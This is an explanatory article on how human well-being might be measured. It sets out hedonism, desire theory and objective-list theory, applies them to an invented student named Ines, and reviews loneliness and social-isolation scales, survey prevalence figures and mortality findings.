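# Measuring human well-being: objective factors, people's own goals, and what happens when happiness becomes a target

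## What is well-being, and what could a measure of it record?

Well-being is what makes a life go well for the person living it. Philosophers have argued since Plato about what it consists of, and economists, psychologists and government statisticians now try to measure it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, publishes a guide for statistics offices called *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). It reports that close to 90% of OECD member countries were collecting data on life satisfaction in national household surveys by 2023.

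There is less agreement on what to measure. A researcher can look up facts about people, such as their health or how many friends they see. She can also ask them how they feel, or ask what they want from their lives and check whether they are getting it. These methods can give quite different results for the same person, partly because people use one word for several things.

### What the word covers

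In everyday speech, "well-being" tends to refer to health. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a doctor's surgery that runs a "Women's Well-being Clinic". Philosophers use the word more broadly, for whatever is good for a person in itself and not merely as a means to something else. Health may be part of that, though hardly anyone thinks it is the whole. Money is the usual example of a mere means. *Subjective theories of well-being* (Heathwood, 2014) points out that if winning the lottery improves your life, it does so through what the money buys, such as college or holidays, and those may in turn be good only for what they lead to. A theory of well-being is an account of which things are good for a person in themselves.

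Well-being is what is good in itself for a person, and a morally good act may not be good for the person who does it. Giving to charity is morally good and benefits the people who receive the help, but it may or may not benefit the giver. In *Human well-being*, a chapter of an introductory textbook, Van Cleave imagines a man who cheats and tramples on others to get to the top, and ends up happy, free and with close relationships. Van Cleave argues that people resent such a man because his life is going well. Plato would have replied that a wrongdoer's soul is in disarray, so his life cannot be going well. Even if Plato was right, being moral and having a life that goes well would still be distinct, and it would take an argument to show that they always occur together.

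Usefulness to others is also separate from well-being. The sociologist Ruut Veenhoven's *Subjective Measures of Well-being* (2004) identifies four ways people use the term "well-being": for living in good surroundings, being able to cope with life, being of worth to the world, and enjoying life. It treats the first two as chances for a good life and the last two as results. The definition above excludes worth to the world, since an inventor whose work saves thousands of people may still have had a miserable life.

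Well-being also differs from mood, which is a passing state. Someone can be unhappy for an afternoon while their life is going well. Well-being can be assessed at a particular moment or over a whole lifetime. Some philosophers think the order of events matters too, so that a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that gets worse, even if both contain the same total amount of good. Well-being can also be negative, as it would be for someone in unending agony.

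Some philosophers doubt that the concept of well-being is useful. In a 1998 book, T. M. Scanlon accepted that personal relations and success in one's rational aims both make a life better. But he thought it unlikely that any theory would explain what such goods have in common or how to compare them, since so much depends on context. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that people do make these comparisons, for instance when deciding whether to take a well-paid job far from friends and family. That seems right, but Scanlon's doubt still has some force against measurement, because anyone who gives a whole life a single score has to compare those goods in the same way for everybody.

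### Three theories

The standard division of theories of well-being into three goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984), he defined each in a sentence and spent most of his pages on the variants.

Hedonism is the theory that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life better or worse for the person living it. Jeremy Bentham, its best-known modern defender, held that the value of a pleasure depends on how long it lasts and how intense it is. J. S. Mill added quality, so that reading Shakespeare could count for more than any amount of animal pleasure. Pleasures include solving a problem or knowing that one's child is happy, so the theory doesn't recommend a life of selfish indulgence. Hedonists disagree about what such different experiences have in common. Some think they share a feeling of pleasantness, while others think a pleasure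 is any experience that the person likes or wants while having it.

According to desire theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, or would want if informed. A person gets what they want when the wanted thing actually happens, whether or not they feel satisfied. If a man strongly wants his friends not to deceive him and they do, he is worse off on this theory even if he never finds out. Versions differ over which desires count: all of them, only those about the person's own life, or only those about the shape of that life as a whole. Informed-desire versions exclude wants that rest on a mistake, such as the wish to eat a dish that will, unknown to the eater, set off an allergy. The theory became prominent with the rise of welfare economics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry recounts, pleasure is inside people's heads and hard to compare, whereas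 economists thought they could infer preferences from choices.

According to objective-list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. Parfit's sample list includes moral goodness, knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty. His examples of bad things include betrayal and the loss of liberty or dignity. A theorist who lists moral goodness is claiming that it benefits the good person, which is the claim Plato needed. Some list theorists explain their lists by saying that each item perfects human nature, others appeal to basic needs, and others think the items have in common only that each makes a life better.

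Under all three theories, much the same things are good for most people most of the time, because most people both want and enjoy health, friends and freedom. The theories differ on whether something can be good for a person who does not want it.

### Two meanings of "objective"

People who call for "objective" measures of well-being may have either of two questions in mind. One, about value, is whether what is good for a person depends on that person's attitudes, on what they want, like or care about. Heathwood calls a theory subjective if it implies that a thing is good in itself for someone only when she has a favourable attitude towards it, or when the thing already involves such an attitude, as being happy about one's job does. On an objective theory, at least one basic good needs no such attitude. Desire theory is therefore subjective and objective-list theory objective. How to classify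 hedonism depends on what pleasure is. If pleasure is simply a sensation, like an itch, a person could have it and not care, so the theory is objective. If liking is part of what pleasure is, the theory is subjective. Van Cleave classes hedonism as objective because someone might sincerely want to be unhappy.

The other question is whether the evidence comes from asking the person. Veenhoven describes objective assessment as outside observers applying explicit criteria, so that any impartial observer would reach the same result. In a self-report, the person applies their own criteria, which they often could not state. His example is a cancer patient who does not know about the tumour and reports feeling in good health.

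Answering one question does not answer the other, so the table combines the possible answers to both. Its examples are reading ability, which might appear on an objective list, and a job the person wants, which a desire theorist would count.

| | Data gathered without asking the person | Data gathered by asking the person |
|---|---|---|
| **Good for her whatever her attitudes** (being able to read) | An examiner marks her reading test | She rates her own reading in a survey |
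| **Good for her because she wants it** (a particular job) | Records show that she applied for the job three times and now holds it | She tells an interviewer that she wanted the job and got it |

People tend to forget the lower left cell. A want is an attitude, but public records often show whether it has been fulfilled. So someone can judge a good life by people's own goals and still distrust surveys. In the upper right cell, the problem is that self-ratings can be poor evidence about facts. Veenhoven reports that most people rate themselves above average when surveys ask how clever they are. Still, a survey question need not be about feelings. The OECD guide makes this point about income, which many surveys ask people to state.

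### Loneliness is a feeling, isolation is a count

Loneliness is not objective in either sense of the word, though it often appears beside health and income in lists of objective factors. The World Health Organization (WHO) report *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) describes it as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person has and those they want. Only the person can report the feeling, and the gap depends on what they want. Social isolation, by contrast, is a lack of contacts or relationships, however the person feels about it. WHO's plain-language summary, *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), adds that people can be lonely in a crowd or among friends who do not understand them.

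The two conditions overlap less than one might expect. *How do social networks, perception of social isolation, and loneliness*, a study of Japanese adults, cites research that found only weak to moderate correlations between them. Among older people, *Gender Differences in Objective and Subjective Social Isolation and Self-Reported Hypertension* separates four groups: those with contact and closeness, those with neither, those who see family and friends often but feel distant from them, and those who rarely see anyone yet feel close to their people. It cites estimates by Chatters and colleagues that 24% of older adults lack contact with family, friends or both, while about 15% feel some degree of isolation. (Not feeling close to anyone is itself a slightly different thing from loneliness, since a person may not mind.)

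Social isolation is difficult to measure. Living alone is a poor indicator, because a person who lives alone may have frequent and supportive company. Researchers often use the Lubben scale, a set of six questions about family and friends, on which a score of 12 or lower commonly indicates a risk of isolation. But *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection* notes that the scale covers perceived support as well as network size and frequency of contact, and that other instruments weight these differently and use different cutoffs, so their results are not interchangeable. WHO defines isolation as a lack of "sufficient" connections, so anyone measuring it must also decide what counts as sufficient.

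### Four kinds of data and one student

Ines, an invented student, is twenty-one and in excellent health. She lives in a rented room, has let her school friendships lapse, and speaks to an aunt about twice a month. She enjoys her days. Within ten years she means to qualify as a vet and open the first animal hospital on the island where she grew up.

Data on outside conditions would come from her medical records and a count of her contacts. Her health is as good as it could be, but she scores 8 on the Lubben scale, well inside the range for being at risk of isolation. The data don't show how much good health it would take to make up for having so few friends. Veenhoven thinks adding different kinds of well-being into one total makes little sense, like adding apples and oranges, and he rejects the United Nations' Human Development Index for that reason.

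When an interviewer asks how she felt yesterday, she says she was calm and absorbed for most of the day and was not lonely. The OECD calls reported feelings like these "affect" and finds them most accurate when people report on a short period, such as the past 24 hours.

To get an overall life rating, the interviewer asks Ines how satisfied she is with her life as a whole, from 0 to 10. She says 7. Her days are better than that, but the question makes her think of everything she has not yet done. The OECD guide also recommends questions about "eudaimonia", the sense of living well and doing worthwhile things. People answering these questions are judging their lives more than reporting how they felt during a particular hour, so the answers fit best with life ratings.

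These three kinds of data have a natural order. *The Exploration of Happiness* (Delle Fave, 2013) summarises a model by the psychologist Chu Kim-Prieto and colleagues that runs from events and circumstances to the emotions they arouse, then to the memory of those emotions, and finally to a judgement of life as a whole. Information can be lost or added at each step, which is one reason Ines's good days do not match her 7.

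Her goals and preferences are not part of that sequence, because they concern a life she does not have yet. She has passed one year of exams, and nearly all of her plan is still ahead of her. An interviewer could also ask her to choose between two improvements, such as a more comfortable year now and a better chance of opening the hospital. She would choose the hospital at once. Economists call such an answer a stated preference, and nobody could have guessed it from her health, her mood or her score of 7.

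A hedonist would look first at how Ines's days feel and would find little wrong. An objective-list theorist who counts friendship as part of well-being would worry about her, however contented she is. A desire theorist's judgment would depend largely on whether the hospital ever opens. The life rating does not correspond to any one of the three theories, although some philosophers have based a theory of well-being on life satisfaction.

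### Measures, proxies and targets

A measure is distinct from what it measures, whichever data it uses. Veenhoven lists nine ways to measure health or illness, including biochemical tests, consumption of painkillers and a single question about how fit one feels. His cancer patient, who feels fit, would do badly on the tests and well on the question, but the tumour would be the same with either measure.

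A proxy is something measurable that stands for something one cannot measure directly. If friendship is what matters, Ines's Lubben score is a proxy for it, and a useful one as long as people with few contacts mostly have few friends. A target is a number that somebody sets out to change. While her university uses the scale only to find students who might welcome some company, the score is just a proxy. It also becomes a target if the university promises to bring every student above 12 and rewards the staff of each residence for doing so. Proxies tend to stop tracking what they stand for once people use them as targets, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, the staff could put Ines on a rota of friendly monthly phone calls, and her score might rise to 14 without her having made a friend.

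## Can something be good for a person who does not want it?

Suppose Ines, the student with few contacts, does not want more friends. A list theorist who counts friendship will still worry about her. A desire theorist will not, unless Ines would want friends if she knew more about what having them is like. Philosophers have argued about this mostly by inventing people whose wants seem to differ from what is good for them. Some of these cases are outlandish, but the dispute affects what a statistician should count as an improvement in Ines's life.

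### The experience machine

*The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) asks readers to imagine a device that stimulates the brain so that a person floating in a tank seems to be writing a great novel or making a friend. She picks the experiences in advance and, once in the tank, believes they are really happening. Other people can use machines too, so nobody has to stay out to look after others. Nozick expected readers to refuse to plug in. He thought people want to do things and not just seem to do them. He also thought they want to be a certain sort of person, and that a body in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, he thought they want contact with a reality that other people did not construct.

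As an argument against hedonism, the case runs:

1. A life on the machine could feel better than a good ordinary life.
2. If hedonism is true, the life that feels better is better for the person living it.
3. But a life on the machine would be worse for her than a good ordinary life.
4. So hedonism is false.

The support for premise 3 is that people turn the machine down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that this support is indirect. The fact that most people care about reality doesn't prove that reality is good for them, but the best explanation of why they care might be that it is.

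Experimenters have looked for other explanations of why people refuse Nozick's experience machine. When Weijers put the 1974 scenario to students, 84% declined to plug in. But about a third of those who declined were ignoring part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break down. Some cited responsibilities to others, a moral reason that has no bearing on their own good. People also tend to prefer whatever situation they are already in. To reduce that bias, Weijers asked about a stranger who had spent half her life on a machine and had most of her enjoyable experiences there. This time 55% chose the machine for her.

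These results weaken the argument but don't refute it, since nearly half the participants still did not choose the machine for the stranger. Roger Crisp and Eden Lin have proposed a cleaner test, comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, one real and one on a machine. When Rowland tried a version of this, more than 90% of participants favoured the real life, but they could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist would say.

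The experience machine is a fairly weak objection to desire theory. Most people want to write the novel, not merely to feel as if they had, so the machine would not give them what they want. Nozick rejected this explanation. In a second, 1989 version of the thought experiment, he wrote that a connection to reality matters whether or not people desire it, and that they desire it because it matters. Polls can't show whether he was right, because they only record what people want. A better test is to consider someone who wants to plug in. Desire theory implies that the machine is good for her. Anyone who thinks she is mistaken about her own good has some reason to believe that some things are good for people whether or not they want them.

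### The man who counts grass

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999, first published 1971) defines a person's good as the plan of life he would choose after careful reflection, knowing all the relevant facts and making no errors of reasoning. Rawls then imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass, and who earns his living by solving hard mathematical problems. Critics of desire theory use this man as a counterexample. If a fully informed person could want above all to count grass, then an informed-desire theory implies that doing so is the best life for him, which the critics find absurd.

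Rawls accepted that counting grass is good for a man if he can enjoy nothing else and there is no feasible way to change him. He said that people would first consider other explanations, for instance that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid company.

This answer is easier to accept than it should be because Rawls's man enjoys counting grass, so a hedonist would also tell him to carry on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which a brilliant Harvard mathematician simply develops an overriding desire to count the grass on the university's lawns. If she gets no pleasure from it, only her desire could make it good for her, and it is much harder to believe that the desire is enough.

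In reply, some desire theorists hope that full information would end such wants, once the grass-counter saw everything else she could be doing. Others say that every want counts, however odd. Bruckner (2016), in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, takes a view close to the second but adds a condition. Getting what you want is good for you if and only if you could, when asked, describe it in a way that lets other people see what appeals to you about it. Someone who wants to watch the sunset because "the colors are gorgeous" meets this condition, but someone who can only say that she was brought up to watch it does not. A grass-counter could also meet it if she could explain what she sees in counting grass.

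Bruckner's condition does not specify which things are worth wanting, so it leaves each person to determine what is good for her. But it makes her good depend on her ability to explain herself, and it isn't clear how it would apply to a baby.

### Wants that shrink

The grass-counter's want is odd, but at least it is her own. In the fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster, in *Sour Grapes*, used the fox to discuss adaptive preferences, wants that have shrunk to fit what a person can get. The fox's wants shrink through a process he is unaware of, whereas a Buddhist might deliberately train himself to want less.

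Elster criticized the utilitarian principle that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If people always came to want whatever they got, any policy would satisfy them, so a government could not use the principle to choose between policies. It also seems wrong to conclude that a fox that has stopped wanting grapes loses nothing when somebody fences off the vines.

The economist Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. Beggars, landless labourers and women dominated by their husbands often learn to be pleased with very little, because wanting more would be unbearable, so a measure based on what they want will understate their deprivation. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who had no reliable supply of clean water but were not angry about it, because they knew no other way of living. After discussing their situation in a government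 programme, they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor.

An informed-desire theorist can account for the women in Andhra Pradesh, because their wants changed when they learned more. People who know exactly what they are missing but have stopped wanting it are a harder case. Elster objects to such wants because they arise through a process the person is unaware of. Nussbaum is concerned instead with what the person goes without, which she judges against a list of ten things everyone should be able to have or do, including bodily health, play and some control over one's surroundings.

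Neither complaint can apply to every adapted want. A runner who loses a leg and comes to care about painting has also fitted her wants to what she can get, and it would be insulting to discount her painting for that reason. To distinguish her from the fox, a theorist needs either a standard for how wants should form, which still leaves a desire theory, or a view about which losses matter, which is already most of an objective list.

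### Railton's demand

The philosopher Peter Railton made what has become the standard case against lists. He wrote in 1986 that it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" to suppose that it might fail to engage him. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Nothing is good for a person unless it engages her, meaning that she wants it or likes it, or would do so in suitable conditions.
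2. If objective-list theory is true, some things are good for a person even though they would never engage her.
3. So objective-list theory is false.

In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant illustrates the appeal of premise 1 with a struggling artist. The artist is poor, miserable and repeatedly rejected, but judges that his life would go worse if he gave up painting and became an accountant. It is puzzling to tell him that he is wrong. If accountancy would make him happier, hedonists have to tell him so too, so the argument also threatens hedonism.

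How much premise 1 rules out depends on which conditions are "suitable". They can't just be the person's present conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood and is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what either would be like, so he stays. Life outside might still be better for him, even though it doesn't appeal to him. So the conditions must include knowing what the alternatives are like. They presumably also include being well enough to want things, since a friend's company can be good for someone whose depression stops her wanting anything.

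Each added condition makes premise 1 exclude less. A list theorist can agree that friendship would engage almost anyone who was well and knew what it was like. The two sides then disagree only about a person who is well, knows what friendship is like and doesn't care for it. Ines may be such a person. In her case Railton's demand seems right, because it is hard to say how friendship would benefit her.

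### Paternalism, and who writes the list

People also object to lists on political grounds. If experts know what is good for Ines, they may feel entitled to impose it on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. Someone can believe that opera is good for people who hate it and also believe that nobody may ever make them go. List theorists can also put autonomy, the informed and reflective living of one's own life, on the list. Coercion then harms the person even when it brings her another good.

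If autonomy is one good on a list, though, enough of the other goods could outweigh it. Anyone who wants a firm ban on interference therefore needs a separate moral principle. Desire theorists need one too, at least if they count informed wants, because an official who claims to know what Ines would want if she understood her situation can overrule her as easily as an official with a list of goods can.

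The question of who decides what goes on the list is harder to answer. The Stanford entry says that philosophers can only go by reflective judgement, and that hedonists and desire theorists rely on it too. That is fair, but list theorists need many more such judgements. They have to defend every item, and to measure anything they also have to say how much of one item makes up for a lack of another. Their lists also differ. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment, but not knowledge or the awareness of beauty, which Parfit included. A desire theorist can leave the items and the weights to the person whose life it is.

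Parfit suggested a compromise in which what is good for someone may be to have the things on the list while also wanting or enjoying them. On this combined view, you don't benefit from knowledge that bores you or from getting something worthless that you want. The view can account for most of the invented cases. The novelist on the machine enjoys herself but has written nothing, the grass-counter has what he wants but it isn't worth having, and Ines would gain nothing from friends she did not care for.

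The combined view handles adaptive preferences much less well. If a girl has learned not to want schooling, then on this view school does her no good until she comes to want or enjoy it. A campaigner could still argue for sending her because she will probably come to do so, but could not say that she is missing something that would be good for her now.

### What would she want if she knew more?

Desire theorists usually answer the hard cases by changing which wants count. Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025) distinguishes three versions of desire theory. An actual-preference theory counts the preferences people have. An ideal-preference theory counts those they would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. An informed-preference theory falls in between and counts the preferences people can form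 using accurate information and careful judgement, even if their information is incomplete and their preferences are partly inconsistent.

The ideal version is the most open to objection, and Railton's own proposal is of this kind. According to *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025), he holds that a thing is good for a person if a fully rational and fully informed version of her would want her actual self to desire it. (Bruckner points out that Railton, in a footnote, declined to equate this with the person's welfare.) Critics turn Railton's complaint about alienation against his own account. They object that somebody who knew everything would be so unlike Ines that it is unclear why that person's wishes should settle what is good for Ines.

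Fumagalli gives up the ideal version and defends the informed one. Some economists and philosophers say that the informed version assumes a perfectly consistent chooser inside each person, for whom psychologists have found no evidence. Fumagalli replies that a researcher can work from choices alone, and describes a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. Under this method, if a person never chooses B when A is available, A is better for her than B. If her choice between them changes with irrelevant features of the situation, such as the wording of the offer, the researcher leaves open which is better, unless one of the choices was a demonstrable mistake. A choice is a mistake if she misunderstood the options, given the information she had, and would have chosen differently had she understood them. The researcher can check her understanding with factual questions.

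The same critics say that nobody can work out what a person's informed preferences are, because there are too many ways to make an inconsistent set consistent. Fumagalli answers that the inconsistencies are rarely so widespread. In experiments, people who notice that they have ranked A above B, B above C and C above A are willing to revise the ranking. And if someone would pay different amounts for the same thing depending on how the seller describes it, a researcher can at least report the lowest and highest amounts. Bernheim concedes that the method may not reveal much where inconsistent choices are pervasive.

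Informed preferences are hard to measure because nobody can observe them the way economists observe choices. Ines says she wants to open an animal hospital. To find out whether she would want it if she knew what running one is like, a researcher has to decide which facts she needs and how vividly she must grasp them, and then guess her answer. Fumagalli agrees that such reconstructions usually depend on assumptions about what welfare is, but attributes this to the notion of welfare rather than to a fault in preference theories. Even so, researchers who use this method cannot claim to be simply taking people at their word.

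Suppose Ines does not want friends but would want them if she were informed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry argues that a desire theorist has to say friends would not be good for her, because she has no desire that friends would fulfil. Saying they would be good for her would turn the theory into an objective list that uses informed desires to find out what belongs on it.

### Is satisfaction with life enough?

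Life satisfaction theory leaves the decision to the actual person, holding that her life goes well to the extent that she judges it to be going well. Its leading defender, L. W. Sumner, presented it in 1996 as a rival to desire theory, but Plant (2025), in *Can I get a little less life satisfaction, please?*, argues that it is itself a desire theory.

Parfit imagines that someone injects you with an addictive drug. From then on, you wake each morning with a very strong desire for more, which you can always satisfy at once, but the drug gives you no pleasure. If every satisfied desire improves a life, the addiction has improved yours. To avoid this result, Parfit considered a "global" desire theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. On this theory, the addiction makes most people's lives worse, because they do not want to be addicts. Plant then asks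 how people could judge their lives as a whole except by comparing how their lives are going with how they want them to go. If there is no other way, life satisfaction theory and global desire theory are equivalent.

Daniel Haybron, another philosopher, had distinguished desire theories from life satisfaction theories on the grounds that satisfying a desire requires actually getting what you want, while being satisfied requires only thinking that you have. Plant answers that either kind of theory can be built on what a person actually gets or on what they believe they get. Some desire theorists count only the belief, while Sumner, who defends a satisfaction theory, says that a man who is content only because he doesn't know of his partner's affairs is not doing well.

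One of Plant's two objections to the shared theory is that it makes well-being whimsical. Suppose you have studied some philosophy and are not King of England. On Monday you decide that all that matters in your life is having studied some philosophy, and on Tuesday that all that matters is being King. The theory implies that your life went from perfect to dreadful overnight, though only your opinion changed. A defender could require the judgement to be sincere. But Plant describes a gay man who was brought up to believe that homosexuality is wrong and cannot shake the belief, though he would like to. If sincere judgements determine well-being, his life is going badly and he has no control over that.

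The objection about whimsy is less damaging to global desire theory than Plant suggests, because people can't start wanting to be king just by deciding to. Plant makes this point in a footnote to explain why a theory that counts all of a person's desires avoids the objection, but the point seems equally true of desires about one's whole life. If so, either global desire theory also avoids the objection or it differs from life satisfaction theory after all.

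Plant also objects that the theory excludes babies and most animals. They cannot form an opinion of their lives as a whole, so on this theory nothing is good or bad for them. Plant imagines an owner who sets fire to his dog to keep warm. The dog howls, but the theory implies that it is no worse off, because it has no view of its life. Asking how the dog would judge its life if it could doesn't help, because an animal able to do that would be a different, cleverer one. A defender also can't easily add that pleasure is good for creatures that make no such judgements, since that would mean accepting that some things are good for them whatever their own view. The objection applies fully to global desire theory too, and it looks decisive against either theory as an account of everyone's well-being. Plant still thinks life satisfaction surveys are useful and suggests relying on them until there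 is something better.

### Preferences as evidence

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who developed his view with Michael McPherson, thinks economists can treat preferences as evidence of well-being without believing that well-being consists in satisfying them. As Fumagalli reports the view, if people are trying to benefit themselves and are good judges of what benefits them, their preferences reliably indicate what is good for them. This holds whichever theory of well-being is true, much as a good doctor's opinion is evidence of an illness but not the illness itself.

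This view makes sense of many difficult cases. The fox's opinion of the grapes is poor evidence because he is no longer a good judge of them. A mother who gives up a career for her child's sake may not be aiming at her own benefit. The view also fits Aristotle's remark that people desire things because they think them good, rather than thinking them good because they desire them.

Hausman admits that people often fail to meet the conditions. Fumagalli adds that it is hard to tell whether someone is a good judge of her own good without some idea of what that good is. Hausman answers that everybody knows health, happiness and enjoyment generally make lives better, and that this knowledge is enough. It is probably enough to show that a preference based on a false label is bad evidence, but it won't settle whether the struggling artist is a good judge, because hedonists and desire theorists would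 assess him differently.

Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences has a similar gap. Fumagalli argues that disputed cases should not count heavily against the theory, because satisfying an informed preference clearly benefits the person in many ordinary cases. But we would expect the same if preferences were merely good evidence of what benefits a person, so the ordinary cases are not evidence for either Fumagalli's view or Hausman's over the other.

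### One account or several

Hausman's approach works only for people who can judge what is good for them, which excludes two-year-olds. In *A Philosophy for the Science of Well-Being* (2017), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova argues that researchers need mid-level theories, each describing well-being for a particular kind of person in particular circumstances, and should stop waiting for one theory that covers everybody. In her account, young children do well when they both develop the abilities that, as far as anyone can tell, will equip them for the future and engage with the world as children should, with curiosity, spontaneity and a sense of security. An account for refugees would presumably give a good deal of weight to safety and legal status, which a survey of settled adults might not ask about.

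Most philosophers still hold that a single theory of well-being applies to everyone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They can accept much of what Alexandrova says by treating the working accounts as lists of what usually causes or indicates well-being in each group. Whichever view is right, a charity that measures children by one account and refugees by another cannot directly compare the scores to see where its money did more good.

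### What each position would have a researcher find out

The table applies these positions to Ines, except for the last, which concerns groups.

| Position | What a researcher would need to find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | How her days feel, hour by hour | A deceived person can have excellent days |
| Actual-desire theory | What she wants, and whether it happens | Her wants may rest on ignorance or have shrunk |
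| Informed-desire theory | What she would want if she understood her options | Nobody can observe this |
| Objective-list theory | Her health, friendships, knowledge and so on | Someone has to choose the items and their weights |
| Parfit's combined view | Which listed goods she has and also wants or enjoys | It needs two kinds of data, and misses goods that a deprived person has learned not to want |
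| Life satisfaction theory | Her own rating of her life | It leaves out anyone who cannot judge a whole life |
| Hausman's evidential view | Her preferences, and whether she is a good judge of her own interests | Checking her judgement takes some prior idea of what is good for her |
| Alexandrova's mid-level theories | Whatever the account for her group specifies | Scores from different groups may not be comparable |

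Researchers with different positions may collect the same answer and use it differently. When Ines says she wants to open the animal hospital, a desire theorist will wait to see whether it opens. Hausman would treat her answer as evidence that running the hospital would be good for her, and want to know whether she had ever worked in one.

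## How well do loneliness, health and other conditions show how a life is going?

Good health and some company benefit most people on any of the three theories, so governments can collect data on both without first deciding what well-being consists of. But loneliness is hard to measure, and health is harder to measure than it seems. Anyone who wants an overall measure also has to decide which conditions to include and how much each one matters.

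### Measuring loneliness

The best-known questionnaire is the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles developed in 1978. It has 20 items, such as how often respondents feel they lack companionship, and the answers add up to a single score. The De Jong Gierveld scale has 11 statements, to which people answer "yes", "more or less" or "no". It separates emotional loneliness, the lack of a close attachment such as a partner or best friend, from social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. A recent widow with plenty of acquaintances might score high on emotional loneliness and low on social loneliness, a difference that a single total would hide.

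Large surveys rarely have room for the full 20-question UCLA loneliness scale. Many use three of its items, about lacking companionship, feeling left out and feeling isolated. None of the three contains the word "lonely", which helps with people who are ashamed to admit they are lonely. Other surveys ask directly, "How often do you feel lonely?" Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) recommends using the three items and the direct question together.

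Alma Economics (2025), in *Research on the measurement of loneliness*, reviewed 50 evaluations of programmes whose participants had answered loneliness questions more than once. The full UCLA scale was the most common, used in 21 studies, but the consultancy found no research comparing how well the scales detect change. Experts it interviewed were worried about this. Most questions ask how often people feel lonely, so someone who is rarely but intensely lonely can get a better score than someone who is often slightly lonely. Going from "often" to "sometimes" may transform a person's life but moves them only one step on the scale. In one large English study, a programme improved participants' well-being while their loneliness scores stayed the same. It was unclear whether their loneliness had not changed or the questions were not sensitive enough to detect a change.

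Findings about isolation also depend on which contacts researchers count. *Social isolation, regardless of living alone, is associated with mortality* followed a group of older people for about eight years, during which 118 died. The study found a statistically significant link with mortality when isolation was defined as seldom having contact at a distance, but not when it was defined as seldom meeting people in person. With so few deaths, the second result is weak evidence that meeting people makes no difference.

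### Why surveys disagree about how many people are lonely

In 2025 the polling company Gallup surveyed about 1,000 people in each of some 140 countries, asking whether they had felt lonely during a lot of the previous day. Roser reports in *Many people feel lonely, especially in poorer countries* that 23% of the world's adults had. In the same year, WHO estimated that loneliness affects one in six people, or about 17%.

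WHO's estimate covers 2014 to 2023, and Gallup's *Over 1 in 5 People Worldwide Feel Lonely a Lot* also gives 23% for 2023, so these figures don't show that loneliness has risen. Much of the disagreement between surveys comes from differences in what counts as lonely. The table adds two more figures, one from a survey Gallup ran with the technology company Meta and one from ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026).

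| Source | What counts as lonely | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Felt lonely "a lot of the day yesterday" | About 140 countries, 2025 | 23% |
| Gallup and Meta | "Very" or "fairly" lonely, after hearing a definition | Worldwide, 2022 | 24% |
| WHO | A painful gap between the connections people want and those they have | Worldwide, 2014–2023 | 1 in 6 |
| ONS | Lonely "often or always" | UK, April 2026 | 6.1% |

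Asking people whether they felt lonely yesterday can give very different results from asking them how often they feel lonely. Suppose everyone in one town feels lonely one day in four, while in another town a quarter of the people feel lonely every day and the rest never do. Gallup's question about yesterday would produce a rate of about 25% in both towns. Asking who is lonely "often or always" would identify the lonely quarter of the second town and perhaps nobody in the first. This difference between the towns is more important than the 25% for understanding how people's lives are going.

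Gallup finds that people report more loneliness on the web than to an interviewer. It also suspects that people in some countries with very high rates may have meant that they were physically alone. Other surveys give much higher figures. In *Loneliness, depression, and generalized anxiety across eight countries*, 38.9% of respondents said they felt lonely. According to *Prevalence of social disconnection in the general adult population*, estimates from 113 countries vary widely, in large part because researchers measured loneliness differently.

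Comparisons between groups who answered the same question are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Roser reports that 28% of adults in countries with a GDP per head below $5,000 were lonely for much of the previous day, compared with 16% in countries above $40,000. WHO's estimates are lower but show the same pattern, with about 24% in low-income countries and 11% in high-income ones. WHO and Gallup disagree about age. WHO finds the highest rates among teenagers, whereas Gallup finds little difference between age groups worldwide, because older people are lonelier in many countries and younger people are lonelier in others, including the United States.

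Lonely people also tend to think their lives are going worse. In *Loneliness around the world*, Leblang and Wesselbaum (2026) analysed Gallup interviews with 218,048 people in 148 countries. People who had been lonely the day before gave lower ratings to both their present lives and the lives they expected in five years, and the connection was strongest in rich countries. Each person was interviewed only once, so the data can't show whether loneliness lowered the ratings or unhappy people were more likely to become lonely.

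### Does loneliness shorten lives?

Many researchers use mortality to show that loneliness and isolation matter. *Loneliness, social isolation, and living alone* pools 86 studies that followed older adults over time. Lonely people died at a rate 14% higher than people who were not lonely (hazard ratio 1.14). The rate was 21% higher for people living alone (1.21) and 35% higher for socially isolated people (1.35), each compared with people who were not. The results varied considerably between studies. Naito, McKee and colleagues (2023) say in *Social isolation as a risk factor for all-cause mortality* that the size of any effect of isolation is unclear, partly because studies measure isolation in different ways.

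The number of social contacts a person has predicts death better than the feeling of loneliness does, but that does not make it a better measure of well-being. A hermit who loves solitude may die earlier than his sociable neighbours and still have had the life he wanted. A lonely person may live to ninety and be miserable throughout.

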